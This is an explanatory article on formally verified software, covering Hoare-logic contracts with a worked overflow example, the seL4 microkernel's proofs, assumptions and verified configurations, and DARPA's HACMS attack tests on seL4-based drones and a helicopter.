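# Formally verified software in safety-critical systems: seL4, CompCert and Airbus avionics

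## What it means to prove that software is correct

Formal verification is the use of mathematical proof, checked or produced by a software tool, to show that a program has a stated property for all the inputs the proof covers. The idea is almost as old as the computer. Blanchard (2025), in *Deductive Proof using Frama-C*, dates the first proof of a program to Alan Turing in 1949, and twenty years later Hoare, in *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming*, set out rules of reasoning that many later tools build on. For a long time the programs with proofs stayed small. In the 2000s Airbus began to use proof on flight-control software for the A380 airliner, and researchers proved the correctness of an operating-system kernel, seL4, and of a compiler for the C language, CompCert. (The kernel is the part of an operating system that runs with full control of the hardware. A compiler translates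 the code people write into instructions for a processor.)

Engineers can only test most software, and the practical question behind this work is whether they can show that a critical program works.

### What testing leaves out

A test runs the program on one input and compares the result with the right answer. Most programs have too many possible inputs to test them all. In *Notes on Structured Programming*, Dijkstra gave the example of a circuit that multiplied two 27-bit integers. There are 2^54 possible pairs, and at some tens of microseconds each, testing them all would take more than 10,000 years. Testers therefore try only a sample of inputs and may miss whole classes of them.

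Choosing the sample cleverly helps, but less than one might think. A common yardstick is coverage, the share of a program's lines and branches that the tests execute. The paper *seL4*, by the kernel's developers, gives a fragment of C that defeats it:

```c
if (x < y) z = x/y; else z = y/x;
```

Two tests, one with x = 4 and y = 2 and one with x = 8 and y = 16, execute every line and take both branches. Yet the program divides by zero when x = −1 and y = 0, and again when x = 0 and y = −1. Any decent tester would think of those pairs here. In a large program, nobody can be sure of having thought of all of them. (Random tests do support a statistical estimate of how often a program fails, though the very low failure rates that aviation requires would take an impractical number of them.)

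A proof avoids sampling by treating x and y as symbols, just as school algebra establishes that (a + b)² = a² + 2ab + b² without trying any numbers. However, the reasoning has to go through the program's text step by step, whereas a tester can run the program without reading its text.

### Contracts and Hoare triples

Proving that software is correct means proving that it meets its specification, a precise statement of what the program must do. For a single function, this is usually a contract with two parts. The precondition is what the caller must ensure is true when the function starts. The postcondition is what the function must make true by the time it finishes. If the caller breaks the precondition, the contract doesn't guarantee anything about what the function does.

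The standard notation for a correctness claim is the Hoare triple, {P} C {Q}. It means that if P is true before the program C runs, and C finishes, then Q is true afterwards. For example, {x = 1} x = x + 2 {x = 3} is a valid triple.

Hoare's rule for assignment, the instruction that gives a variable a new value, works backwards from the postcondition. To find what must hold before the assignment x = x + 2 so that x equals 3 afterwards, replace x with x + 2 in the postcondition. This gives x + 2 = 3, or x = 1. The rule of consequence allows the precondition P of any proved triple to be strengthened and its postcondition Q to be weakened. Loops are harder because the proof needs an invariant, a statement that is true when the loop starts and that every pass through the loop preserves, and a person usually has to think of it.

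The postcondition Q has to hold only if C finishes, so a program that loops forever satisfies every postcondition, even a false one. Logicians call this conditional guarantee partial correctness. Total correctness adds a proof that the program stops, typically by finding a quantity that shrinks on every pass through a loop and cannot shrink forever.

### A worked example: clamping a control command

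Suppose a flight computer moves a control surface in steps. It holds the current command, receives a requested change, adds the two, and keeps the result between a lower and an upper limit so as not to drive the surface past its stops. In C:

```c
int next_command(int cur, int delta, int lo, int hi) {
    int r;
    int s = cur + delta;
    if (s < lo)      r = lo;
    else if (s > hi) r = hi;
    else             r = s;
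    return r;
}
```

What should the contract say? The obvious candidate is that the result lies between lo and hi. But a function that always returned lo would satisfy that too, and the surface would never move. An exercise from FLOLAC, a summer school on logic in Taiwan, takes students through this trap with a nearly identical function. They first prove that the result is in range, then add that a value already in range comes back unchanged, and then have to decide whether the specification is complete. It isn't, because a function that answered a value below the minimum with the maximum would still pass. The draft C++ standard's chapter *Algorithms library* has a complete contract for its own clamp function, in prose, including the precondition that the lower limit be no greater than the upper one. Adapted to next_command, the contract is:

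- **P:** lo ≤ hi
- **Q1:** if cur + delta < lo, then r = lo
- **Q2:** if cur + delta > hi, then r = hi
- **Q3:** if lo ≤ cur + delta ≤ hi, then r = cur + delta

The proof works back from the postcondition to the weakest precondition, the least demanding condition at the start that guarantees Q1 to Q3 at the end. The if-statement splits the proof into three cases, and in each, s stands for cur + delta.

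1. If s < lo, the code sets r to lo, which is what Q1 requires. Q2 would require hi, but it applies only if the sum is also above hi, and P rules that out: a number below lo cannot be above hi when lo ≤ hi. Q3 does not apply.
2. If s ≥ lo and s > hi, the code sets r to hi, as Q2 requires. The other clauses do not apply.
3. If lo ≤ s ≤ hi, the code sets r to s, as Q3 requires.

That proves every case. The range property, lo ≤ r ≤ hi, follows from Q1 to Q3 together with P, so the rule of consequence establishes it without a separate proof. The precondition is needed because Q1 and Q2 can conflict without it. If lo = 10, hi = 0 and the sum is 5, Q1 requires the program to return 10 and Q2 requires it to return 0.

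All of this is sound reasoning about integers. But a C int is not an integer in the mathematician's sense. On most current machines it has 32 bits and stops at 2,147,483,647. GNU's *Basics of Integer Overflow* explains that when signed arithmetic passes the limit, the C standard leaves the behaviour undefined, so the program may do anything at all. A verification tool can account for this. Frama-C, a platform for analysing C code from the French research institute CEA-List, can insert an assertion before each addition that the sum lies between INT_MIN and INT_MAX, the smallest and largest values an int can hold. The weakest precondition of next_command then includes

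INT_MIN ≤ cur + delta ≤ INT_MAX

and lo ≤ hi does not imply it. The proof fails at the addition.

The failure points to a real bug. With limits of −1,000 and 1,000, a faulty sensor might lead to a cur of 2,000,000,000 and a delta of 500,000,000. If the compiled code wraps around, as it often does, the sum becomes −1,794,967,296. Because this is below the lower limit, the function returns −1,000, which is full deflection in the wrong direction. A range check alone would not detect the error, since −1,000 is within the limits.

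There are two reasonable repairs. One is to strengthen the precondition, for example by requiring cur and delta each to lie within a billion of zero. This leaves the code unchanged but requires every caller to prove the stronger condition. The other is to compute the sum in 64 bits, which can hold the sum of any two 32-bit numbers, so P is enough. Checking for wraparound after the addition is unsafe because, as GNU's *Signed Overflow Examples* warns, compilers may optimise on the assumption that signed overflow never occurs.

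Hoare's 1969 paper already dealt with this problem by listing three things a machine might do on overflow (never complete the operation, stick at the largest value, or wrap around). The programmer adopts one of them as an axiom. As written, next_command is correct on a machine that sticks at the largest and smallest values, but wrong on some others.

A program that has been proved correct can still fail if the proof ignores integer overflow. *Extra, Extra* (Bloch, 2006) reports that the binary search Jon Bentley proved correct and tested in the textbook *Programming Pearls* contained a bug for two decades. It computed the midpoint of a range as (low + high) / 2, and that sum overflows for arrays of about a billion elements. Bloch had written the same bug into Java's standard library. Computer-checked proofs can also leave out overflow. In *Deductive Program Verification with Frama-C* (Frade),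 Frama-C proves all three goals for an absolute-value function but warns that it has assumed there are no run-time errors (illegal operations such as overflow or division by zero). *Proof of Programs with Frama-C* (Kosmatov, Prevosto and Signoles, 2013) uses the same function to teach students that a proof can fail because the most negative int has no positive counterpart.

### Three ways of getting a proof

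No tool can decide for every program and every specification whether the program meets the specification. Rice's theorem, a result in computability theory, shows that this limit applies to every non-trivial property of what programs do. Every practical method is therefore inexact or not fully automatic, and the main methods differ considerably in how much human work they require.

Abstract interpretation requires the least manual work. It analyses the program using approximations instead of exact values, so one pass covers all executions. The version in Frama-C tracks sets of values and intervals, according to course slides from Université Grenoble Alpes. If cur lies in [−1000, 1000] and delta in [−50, 50], then s lies in [−1050, 1050] and cannot overflow, which the analysis finds without anyone writing a contract. The method is usually used to prove the absence of run-time errors, not that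 the program does everything it is meant to do. Its approximations can also cause false alarms, which somebody has to investigate. If x lies in [0, 10] and y is a copy of x, then x − y + 1 is always 1, but an analysis that knows only the two intervals computes [−9, 11]. Because that interval contains zero, the analysis warns of a possible division by zero if the program divides by x − y + 1.

Deductive verification with automatic solvers can prove full contracts like the one above. People write the contracts and loop invariants, the tool turns the code and contracts into logical formulas called verification conditions, and a solver tries to prove each one. In real projects, the solver often can't handle some of the formulas, as *Neural Theorem Proving for Verification Conditions* (2026) describes, and people then have to add annotations or prove the remainder by hand.

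In interactive proof, a person writes a proof in a proof assistant, such as Isabelle/HOL, Rocq (formerly Coq) or Lean, and the software checks it. This method can prove almost any property that can be stated mathematically, including functional correctness, which means that the program does everything its specification says and nothing else. It also takes far more work. *VeriBase* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that the proof of seL4 has more than 200,000 lines for about 7,500 lines of C.

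Engineers can also combine these methods. *Testing or Formal Verification* (Moy and Ledinot, 2013) reports that for flight-control code at the aircraft maker Dassault Aviation, abstract interpretation proved about 85 percent of the assertions, and deductive proof with automatic solvers proved the rest.

### Refinement

Contracts suit single functions. For a whole system the specification is often a model, a simpler description of the same system, and the thing to prove is refinement:

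behaviours(implementation) ⊆ behaviours(specification)

A proof of correctness shows that the implementation does only what its specification allows. The implementation need not do everything the specification allows, because a good specification leaves choices open. For example, a specification for searching a sorted list might allow any position where the value occurs. For the value 5 in the list 2, 5, 5, 9, counting from zero, it allows positions 1 and 2. A binary search that checks position 1 first always returns 1, so its set of possible results, {1}, is a subset of the allowed set, {1, 2}.

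To prove refinement, one usually relates the states of the implementation to those of the specification, then shows that every step of the implementation matches some step of the specification and preserves the relation. Any property that holds for each behaviour of the specification then also holds for each behaviour of the implementation. Refinements can be chained, so a proof can go from an abstract model to code in stages. Properties that compare several behaviours, such as whether a secret can influence what an outsider sees, do not carry over automatically and need a separate argument.

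### What a proof rests on

The trusted computing base is everything that must work correctly for a guarantee to hold but has not been proved correct. For next_command, it includes the compiler, the processor, and the tool that gave the C code its mathematical meaning.

Trusting a proof also means trusting whatever checked it. A proof of 200,000 lines is too long for anyone to referee, and proof assistants deal with this by separating the search for a proof from the check. The search can use any method, including guesswork and buggy software. It produces a proof object, which a small program called the proof assistant's kernel (unrelated to an operating-system kernel) checks against a fixed set of logical rules. *QED at Large* (Ringer, Sergey and colleagues, 2020) calls this design requirement the de Bruijn criterion. A mistake in the search can waste months, but it cannot get a false theorem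 past a correct checker, however long the proof is. seL4's developers estimated that an independent checker for their proof would take a few hundred lines of code.

Solver-based tools are weaker in this respect. *AlgoVeri* (2026) points out that a result from Dafny, a language with built-in verification, depends on a very large solver with a known history of bugs. This is a reason to treat such results with some caution but hardly to dismiss them, since a solver bug would matter only if it happened to hide a fault in the program.

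No proof checker can establish that a theorem is the one people needed. Hoare looked forward to proofs of program, compiler and hardware together, which would allow predictions "with a confidence limited only by the reliability of the electronics". Short of that, every result in the field has the same form: *if these assumptions hold, this code has this property*. Judging a result requires identifying the property, the code and the assumptions. For the 64-bit version of next_command, the property is the contract Q1 to Q3. The code is that one function, not the software that calls it or the motor it controls. The assumptions are that lo ≤ hi and that the trusted computing base works. If the repair had limited the inputs instead, there would be another assumption, about what the sensor can deliver, which someone would have to establish by examining the sensor.

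## The seL4 kernel: what was proved and what was assumed

seL4 is a small operating-system kernel from NICTA, a research centre funded by the Australian government, and UNSW Sydney. The team began designing it and proving it correct in 2005. According to the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 News*, they finished on 29 July 2009, when they eliminated the last "sorry" from the proof. ("Sorry" is Isabelle's marker for a theorem that somebody has assumed but not yet proved.) No kernel intended for real use had had a computer-checked proof of its code before. Researchers have since extended the proof in both directions, up to security properties and down to machine code.

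Verifying a kernel is more worthwhile than verifying most software because a kernel runs in the processor's privileged mode, where nothing protects the rest of the system from its errors. One bug can crash the computer or give an attacker control of it.

### Microkernels and capabilities

Mainstream operating systems put device drivers, file systems and network code into the kernel, which makes it very large. A microkernel contains only the code that must run in privileged mode. seL4 has 10,000 to 12,000 lines of code and provides threads, address spaces, calls between programs, simple signals and interrupt handling. Everything else runs as ordinary programs, which the kernel keeps apart, so a crash in the network driver need not affect the program that controls steering. The drawback is that somebody has to build everything else. In *seL4*, a 2026 overview, Gernot Heiser, one of the kernel's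 creators, calls it "the assembly language of OSes".

seL4 controls access through capabilities. A capability is a token that identifies one object, such as a page of memory, a thread or a communication channel, and carries rights to use it. Only the kernel can create these tokens, and a program without a capability for an object cannot act on it.

Most operating systems instead keep a list of who may use each object and check the identity of the program making the request. This allows the confused deputy attack. Suppose a logging service may write to any file, and a hostile client requests that it write its log over the password file. Because the write comes from the logging service, the system allows it. Under a capability system, the client would have to supply a capability for the password file, which it doesn't have.

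Capabilities also control memory. When the system starts, the kernel gives the first user program capabilities for all free memory. A program that wants the kernel to create a thread, for example, has to supply the memory for it from its own share. The kernel therefore cannot run out of memory, and one program cannot deprive another of memory by making the kernel use it up. The owner of a capability can revoke it, which invalidates every copy derived from it.

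### The scheduler as an example of refinement

The proof connects four descriptions of the kernel. The abstract specification defines what each kernel call does, in about 4,900 lines of Isabelle. The executable design defines how each call does it, using concrete data structures. The third description is the C code, and the fourth is the binary, the instructions that the processor runs. The developers wrote the executable design in Haskell, a programming language close to mathematics, and a tool translated it into Isabelle. They could connect the Haskell version to a hardware simulator and run real programs on it before they rewrote the design in C by hand for speed.

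The scheduler, which chooses the next thread to run, shows how these levels are related. For example, a system might have four threads. Thread A has priority 3 but is waiting for a message. Threads B and C have priority 2, thread D has priority 1, and all three are ready to run.

The abstract specification has no scheduling policy. It lets the kernel choose any thread that is ready, or the idle thread, which does nothing:

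allowed = {B, C, D, idle}

The executable design searches the thread queues from highest priority to lowest and picks the first thread that is ready. If A is still in its queue but not ready, the search removes it and moves on to the next queue, where it picks B from the front. The abstract specification allows B, C, D or idle, so picking B is a correct refinement. The C code follows the same rule, with the queues stored as linked lists.

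The proof must cover every possible state. The choice of thread is the easier part to verify, because the code checks that a thread is ready before switching to it. The queues are harder because they repeat information in each thread's own record, and the developers had to prove that the two always agree. For example, when a program changes a thread's priority, the kernel must move the thread from its old queue to the new one. If it changed only the priority, a later call would try to remove the thread from a queue it wasn't in, and could corrupt the list.

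Such a statement about all reachable states is called an invariant. It is like the loop invariants of the previous section but applies to the whole kernel. Any kernel function might overwrite a queue, so the proof has to show that none does. Klein, Andronick and colleagues (2014) count more than 150 invariants in *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*. Proving them took 80 percent of the effort of connecting the specification to the design.

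The most intricate invariants concern the reuse of memory. Before the kernel turns an old object's memory into something new, it has to be sure that nothing still refers to the object. A search of the whole system would be slow. seL4 only checks whether the capability for that region of memory has any descendants, which takes a quick pointer comparison. Why is that enough? The developers proved three things:

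1. If an object is live, meaning that it refers to other objects, there is a capability for it somewhere.
2. A capability for an object inside a region always descends from the capability for the region.
3. If an object x refers to an object y, then y holds a reference that leads back to x.

If the region's capability has no descendants, no object in the region is live. Therefore nothing can still refer to an object in the region, because that object would then refer back and so be live.

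Using the invariants, the developers proved in Isabelle that the design refines the abstract specification and that the C code refines the design, so the C code also refines the specification. The model lets user programs make any change to the memory they can access, so the result covers malicious programs as well as buggy ones. If the assumptions hold, the result also implies that the kernel never follows a null pointer, overruns a buffer, divides by zero or enters an infinite loop.

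The theorem guarantees only what the specification states. The abstract specification always allows the scheduler to pick the idle thread, so a kernel that never ran any other thread would satisfy the scheduling part of the specification. A guarantee that higher-priority threads run first has to come from the theorem about the executable design, which includes that rule.

### Taking the compiler out of the trusted base

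The 2009 proof went only as far as the C code, so it assumed that GCC, the open-source compiler, translated that code correctly into a binary. GCC is far larger than seL4 and has bugs. It might also compile the code under a different reading of C from the one used in the proof, since the language standard is ambiguous in places and kernels deliberately violate it.

The developers first tried CompCert, the compiler with its own correctness proof, but the verified kernel crashed when compiled with it. The crash occurred because the instructions for linking the compiled pieces together relied on GCC-specific behavior, and it was easy to fix. A deeper problem was that seL4 converts integers to pointers when it manages page tables, in a way that does not obey the C standard. CompCert compiled this code as the developers wanted, but its theorem appeared to cover only programs that obey the standard.

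*Translation Validation for a Verified OS Kernel* (Sewell, Myreen and Klein, 2013) uses translation validation, which checks the compiler's output instead of the compiler. The method starts from a mathematical model of the Arm instruction set that Myreen and a colleague had already compared extensively with real processors. One tool uses the model to work out what each compiled function does and express it in logic. A second tool converts this description, and the description of the same function in C, into a common form. Automatic solvers then try to prove that the binary function refines the C function. For loops, the tool looks for points at which the two versions can run in step and reasons by induction from one point to the next.

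If GCC miscompiles a function, the proof fails and the developers find out. A bad binary would pass only if the validation tool or its solvers failed to detect the same fault that GCC had introduced. Assuming that this won't happen is a much weaker assumption than that GCC always compiles correctly. The check found no genuine compiler bugs, only harmless differences between how GCC and the proof interpret C.

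Sewell and colleagues validated every function that the original proof covered, for binaries compiled at GCC's first level of optimisation. At the second level, which developers normally use, Klein and colleagues reported validating 214 of 266 functions. Most of the rest contained hardware instructions that the model did not include. In 2014, full assurance therefore required the first level, which made kernel calls about 15 to 38 percent slower.

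### What the security theorems mean

A kernel could match its specification perfectly and still be insecure if the specification allowed one program to read another's secrets. The developers therefore proved security properties of the specification itself. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Proofs* defines them in terms of an application running on the kernel:

- **Integrity:** it cannot change data without authorisation.
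- **Availability:** it cannot interfere with other applications' access to resources.
- **Confidentiality:** it cannot learn information from other applications without authorisation.

In these theorems, a policy defines what is authorised. The policy is a diagram in which each component is a node and each arrow represents one component's authority over another. A state s fits a policy p if no component has more authority in s than the arrows in p give it. The authority confinement theorem states that if s fits p, so does every state that a kernel call can lead to from s, which means no sequence of calls can give a component authority beyond what p allows.

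The theorem doesn't hold for every policy. An arrow that lets one component grant capabilities to another would let authority spread, so the theorem excludes such arrows between separate components. It also requires that the running component not have full control over another. Since this condition applies only to the running component, designers can still include a trusted manager with wider powers and use the theorem for the other components.

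Integrity is a property of individual runs of the system, so refinement ensures that a proof of it for the abstract specification also holds for the C code. The developers completed that proof in 7.4 person-months and estimated that proving integrity directly for the C code would have taken roughly ten times the effort.

Confidentiality is defined by comparing two runs. If the runs look identical to component B but differ in a secret that component A holds, and the policy gives A no route to B, they must continue to look identical to B. Refinement does not preserve this property. The abstract scheduler could choose B or C, so an implementation that chose B when a secret bit was 0 and C when it was 1 would be a correct refinement but would leak the bit. The developers had to remove such free choices from the specification and repair the existing proofs, which took 18.5 person-months. They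 also changed the scheduler to run groups of threads, called domains, in fixed time slots. The confidentiality theorem applies between domains, not between threads in the same domain.

Until 2026, developers who wanted this guarantee had to fix the time slots permanently when they compiled the kernel. Proofcraft (2026), a company founded by leaders of the seL4 verification, added and verified a way to switch schedules, so that a system can use long slots while it starts up and short ones afterwards.

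The security proofs revealed several ways for information to escape, such as through the deletion of objects, and some of these surprised people who had worked on seL4 for years. The developers dealt with most of them by adding conditions on how the system must be set up, so the guarantee holds only if whoever configures the system meets those conditions. One 32-bit Arm version also has a verified program that sets up the components at start-up from a written description.

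### Effort, and why it grows so quickly

Published figures for the cost of the first proof differ because people count different things. Klein and colleagues give a breakdown:

| Work | Person-years |
|---|---|
| Designing and writing the kernel | 2.2 |
| Reusable frameworks and tools | 9 |
| Writing the formal specifications | 0.5 |
| Proof that the design refines the specification | 8 |
| Proof that the C refines the design | 3 |
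| Later: proof of an optimised message path | 0.4 |
| Later: security proofs | 4.1 |
| Later: binary verification | 2 |
| Later: model of how capabilities are distributed | 2 |

The two refinement proofs took 11 person-years. The total is 20.5 person-years, usually rounded to 20, when the frameworks and specifications are included, and 22.7 when the kernel itself is added. Later work brought the verification effort to about 29 person-years by 2014.

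The line counts vary too. The developers' original paper, *seL4*, gives 8,700 lines of C in total but 7,500 when describing what the proof covers. The difference matches the roughly 1,200 lines of start-up code that the proof omits. Heiser's overview gives 8,500 lines. All these accounts agree on 200,000 lines of proof, including libraries and automatically generated parts. The proofs have since grown to well over a million lines and cover more properties and processors.

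In 2014, the developers estimated that a similar new kernel would need 6 person-years of proof and 2 of development, or about $127 per line of code. That is double the cost of ordinary engineering according to a standard estimating tool, but well below the industry's rule of thumb of $1,000 per line for software certified to a high security level. The actual cost of seL4 was $362 per line, which is also below the rule of thumb.

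It still isn't feasible to verify a mainstream kernel in the same way. *seL4* reports that verification effort grows with the square of the size of the specification. Dividing a system into k independent modules could in theory cut the effort to 1/k, but the functions of a microkernel depend heavily on one another. A mainstream kernel is about a thousand times larger than a microkernel. If its specification were larger in proportion, a proof would take a million times the effort, or 11 million person-years. The rule surely isn't accurate at that scale, but the estimate helps explain why the developers kept moving code out of the kernel.

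Changing a verified kernel also means updating its proof, which can take longer than writing the code. Small optimisations took a day to write and two or three days to verify. Adding a new kind of capability for replying to messages changed less than 5 percent of the code but broke assumptions throughout the proof, which took about a person-year to repair.

### What testing and proof found

By the time the developers began to compare the C code with the design, students had used the kernel in several projects and a version for Intel processors was under way. Testing and use had revealed 16 defects in the C code, and the proof revealed another 144. Most were typing errors, misreadings of the design, or places that somebody had forgotten to update. In one, the code checked for the absence of an interrupt by comparing a value with NULL, but the hardware uses 0xFF to signal that there is no interrupt.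 Many of these defects could have crashed the kernel or opened a security hole, even though they were simple.

The kernel was young, and nobody had tested it as an aircraft manufacturer would. Further testing would have caught some of the 144 bugs, so the counts don't show that proof finds nine times as many bugs as testing. The earlier step from specification to design is more revealing, because the Haskell prototype had already been tested fairly thoroughly. That step led to some 500 changes, about half of them to fix bugs in the algorithms or the design, such as missing checks on user input.

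Verifying seL4's fast path later revealed a few errors in rare cases there too. The fast path is highly tuned code that provides a separate route through the kernel for handling short messages, the operation that matters most for speed. The extra checks needed to fix the errors increased the time per message from 224 processor cycles to 259, though further optimisation reduced it to 227.

The seL4 Foundation reports that nobody has found a functional correctness defect in the verified code in more than 15 years of testing and use since 2009. The Foundation promotes seL4 and has an interest in this record, but the code and proofs have been public since 2014, so a defect would be hard to hide. The Foundation also acknowledges small defects in every class of code that the proofs don't cover, even in verified configurations.

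### The assumptions

The seL4 Foundation's *What the Proofs Assume* lists what can still go wrong. On Arm, the kernel includes about 340 lines of assembly, which are instructions written directly for the processor, and it includes a similar amount on other architectures. This code handles entry to and exit from the kernel and some access to hardware. The developers review it by hand but have not proved it correct. In July 2026, the Foundation's *seL4 Version 16.0.0 Release* announced a fix for a fault in this area that affected verified configurations. When switching between certain threads on Arm, the kernel could let one thread overwrite a register value that belonged to another.

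The boot code is a larger gap. The theorems apply only once the kernel is in memory in a consistent initial state, and the 1,200 lines that get it there have not been verified. The developers once verified the design of an earlier version of this code.

A processor keeps copies of recently used data in caches, and copies of recent address translations in a table called the TLB. The kernel has to clear out stale copies at the right moments. The proof's model of the machine has no caches or TLB, so the proof does not rule out mistakes in this step. One such mistake was in every release for 32-bit Arm until July 2026. A program with enough capabilities could crash the whole system by requesting cache maintenance on a page that was no longer mapped. Systems built with the two standard seL4 frameworks did not give components those capabilities, but the seL4 Foundation still rated the bug critical.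 The original paper's claim that seL4 "will never crash" was always conditional on the proof's assumptions, one of which this bug violated.

The kernel's own memory accesses also go through address translation. The developers proved the conditions that they believe make this safe, but the proof assistant did not check that the list of conditions was complete. Human error is therefore possible here in a way that it isn't in the rest of the proof.

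The hardware has to work as the manufacturer describes. Heat or radiation can corrupt memory, and so can Rowhammer, an attack that reads or writes the same memory so intensively that nearby bits change. Mathematical models of the Arm and RISC-V instruction sets now exist, but a particular chip may not follow them.

Some devices, such as network cards, can write to memory without going through the processor. A faulty or malicious one could overwrite the kernel. The proof assumes that such devices are absent or work correctly, so somebody has to verify their drivers too. Many computers have a unit that restricts which addresses a device can reach, but according to the seL4 Foundation's *Verified Configurations*, the proof does not account for this unit in any verified configuration.

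Timing channels affect only confidentiality. One program's activity changes what is in the caches, which affects how quickly the next program runs, so the second program can learn something about the first by timing its own execution. The proof covers information stored in the kernel but not timing channels. Software alone may not be able to close them. Sison (2026), a researcher at UNSW, describes tests in which x86 and Arm processors had no way to clear much of the state inside a core, which made some channels impossible to close.

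Translation validation has already removed the compiler from the list of assumptions on some processors. Sison reports progress on a proof, down to the C code, that seL4 can prevent timing leaks, and also reports experiments on a RISC-V processor with hardware support. None of the four verification projects in the seL4 Foundation's *Development Roadmap* covers assembly, boot code, caches or device access, and the developers still depend on review and testing for these. Version 17.0.0, released later in 2026, followed an audit of the unproved code in verified configurations and work on unverified configurations. The AI company Anthropic reported some of the problems that this version fixed.

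### Which versions have which proofs

A proof applies to a particular configuration, meaning a processor type and a set of kernel options. It may not cover a system that uses a different option.

| Version of seL4 | C code meets specification | Integrity | Confidentiality | Binary matches C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit Arm | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 32-bit Arm, with virtual machines | Yes | No | No | No |
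| 64-bit Arm, with virtual machines | Yes | Yes | Yes (August 2026) | No |
| 64-bit RISC-V | Yes, except the fast path (in progress) | Yes | Yes | Yes, but see below |
| 64-bit x86 | Yes, except the fast path | No | No | No |
| Mixed-criticality, 64-bit RISC-V | Yes (June 2026) | No | No | No |
| Mixed-criticality, 64-bit Arm | In progress | No | No | No |
| Mixed-criticality, 32-bit Arm | Design only | No | No | No |

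The top row also varies by board. One of the two listed 32-bit Arm boards without virtual machines has a proof of functional correctness only. *The seL4 verification project*, by Trustworthy Systems, the UNSW group behind the kernel, reports a proof of correct compilation for the RISC-V binary, but the Foundation's list of configurations does not include one. Anyone who depends on that proof should check the exact version.

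The two dated entries are newer than several official status pages. Proofcraft completed the confidentiality proof for 64-bit Arm in August 2026. These processors are widely used, and until then seL4 users had no proof that the kernel kept data confidential on them.

The mixed-criticality version is for systems in which a safety-critical task shares a processor with less important ones. For example, a control loop might need 20 milliseconds of processing in every 100. If the loop had top priority, it would meet its deadline, but the computer might lose network packets while it ran. The mixed-criticality kernel can let a network driver interrupt the loop for at most 2 microseconds in every 10. This limits the driver to a fifth of the processor, so the loop still meets its deadline. Proofcraft's functional correctness proof for RISC-V shows that the code for these limits meets its specification.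 The work also uncovered some of the faults that version 16.0.0 fixed.

Deadlines also depend on the kernel's worst-case execution time, the longest that a kernel call can take on given hardware. The developers calculated bounds on this time for an older Arm processor by automatically analysing the binary. Arm later stopped publishing the instruction timings that the analysis needs, and the developers have since repeated the analysis for open-source RISC-V cores.

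Every entry in the table is for a single processor core. Lewis (2024), in *seL4 Multikernel Roadmap and Concurrency Verification*, qualifies the claim that seL4 is the most highly assured kernel in the world with "only when running on a single core". A version for several cores exists, but it has no proof. Concurrency makes verification much harder because the steps of different cores can interleave in many ways. Two cores that take 10 steps each can interleave them in 184,756 orders.

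In 2016, researchers at Yale University used Rocq to verify a version of their research kernel, CertiKOS, in which several cores run the same kernel at once and locks protect shared data. For now, the seL4 developers plan to take the easier approach of running a separate copy of the kernel on each core. Each copy remains sequential, so most of the existing proof still applies. The seL4 Foundation expects this work to finish in the third quarter of 2028.

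## Attack tests and deployments of seL4 in aircraft and cars

A car or an aircraft runs far more code than anyone could prove correct. seL4 is useful there if it can stop faults and attackers in the unproved code from reaching the software that steers. DARPA, the US military's research agency, tested this between 2012 and 2017 in its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) programme. It hired professional attackers to break into several vehicles, had researchers and engineers rebuild the software, and then let the attackers try again.

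### The vehicles and the rules

The programme's air team worked on a small quadcopter with open-source software and on Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a 4,700-pound helicopter that can fly itself or carry a pilot. Researchers developed their methods on the quadcopter, and Boeing's engineers then applied them to the helicopter. In the final design, each aircraft had a flight computer, which read the sensors and kept the aircraft in the air, and a mission computer, which handled the radio link, the route and the camera.

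*The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) describes the rules of the attack tests. The attackers had six weeks with the original vehicles and another six after each of the first two rebuilds. They had the source code and all the design documents. They were not allowed to attack the hardware or use radio jamming, which software can't prevent. The designers assumed that any command from an authorised operator was legitimate, even one to crash, so the vehicles had no defence against someone who had stolen an operator's identity.

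The attackers took control of the original quadcopter in flight and shut out its operator. Cofer, Gacek and colleagues (2018), in *A Formal Approach to Constructing Secure Air Vehicle Software*, report that the attackers compromised the original helicopter within an hour, through configuration and memory faults in third-party components. The attackers could have crashed it or flown it wherever they liked.

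### How the engineers divided the software

The helicopter's original mission software was a single application of 87,000 lines on Linux, with no internal barriers. An attacker who got into any part of it could reach the rest. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World*, an article by seL4's developers, sets out how to convert such a system:

1. Put the whole system, Linux included, into one virtual machine on top of seL4. This doesn't make anything safer, but the next step depends on it.
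2. Split the system into several virtual machines and allow only the communication they need.
3. Rewrite the most critical parts as small programs that run directly on seL4, without Linux.

Boeing rewrote the flight-control part of the mission software. It left the camera software and the data recorder largely unchanged and ran each in its own Linux virtual machine. New components checked that each command came from an authenticated ground station with the authority to give it.

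This division makes the security argument much shorter. For example, the quadcopter's flight computer must receive only authenticated commands. In the simplified design that the developers describe, only the cryptography component has a channel to the flight computer, so every message must pass through that component, which drops any that fail the check. If seL4 enforces the channels and this component works, the requirement holds whatever Linux or the camera software does.

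However, isolation does not protect against false data sent over a permitted channel. In one flight mode the helicopter circles the point its camera is aimed at, so a corrupted camera program could send it to the wrong place without breaching the isolation. Boeing therefore added a geofence, a component that rejects routes outside a permitted area and stops the helicopter if it is about to leave that area.

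### How the rebuilt aircraft did

The first rebuilt quadcopter ran a small real-time operating system called eChronos instead of seL4. The team had rewritten about 80,000 lines of the quadcopter's software, largely in Ivory, a language that rules out common memory errors. The attackers failed to break in during their six weeks, but that result can't be attributed to seL4.

The second round is much better evidence about the kernel. By then both aircraft ran seL4 on their mission computers, and the attackers were given administrator access to the Linux virtual machine that ran the camera software, as if they had already broken into it. Only the kernel and a few narrow channels separated them from the flight software. After six weeks they had not escaped from the virtual machine or disrupted either aircraft. In one test they attacked the quadcopter from inside the virtual machine during flight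 and destroyed the camera software, but the aircraft kept flying.

In the best-known test, on 9 February 2017, the helicopter flew under cyberattack with a person on board. On a first flight with the old software, a virus from an infected maintenance device disabled the camera. With the new software, the virus could not leave the data recorder's partition. Modified camera software then tried to draw the helicopter towards a mountain outside its permitted area, but the geofence stopped it.

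DARPA's *Revolutionizing Cyber Resiliency for Military Systems* (2025) describes this as a test in which the agency risked the lives of two test pilots on the attackers failing. But the final project report, Rockwell Collins' *Secure Mathematically-Assured Composition of Control Models* (2017), describes one safety pilot, who could override the computers at any time. The team had planned both attacks in advance, and Boeing itself had written the one on the camera. The flight was a demonstration, and the six-week tests deserve more weight as evidence.

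The attackers concluded in their final report, which Cofer and colleagues quote, that the vehicles resisted "most forms of attack to a degree rarely seen even in hardened, fielded systems". The attackers found no memory corruption, arithmetic faults or failures of isolation in the verified components.

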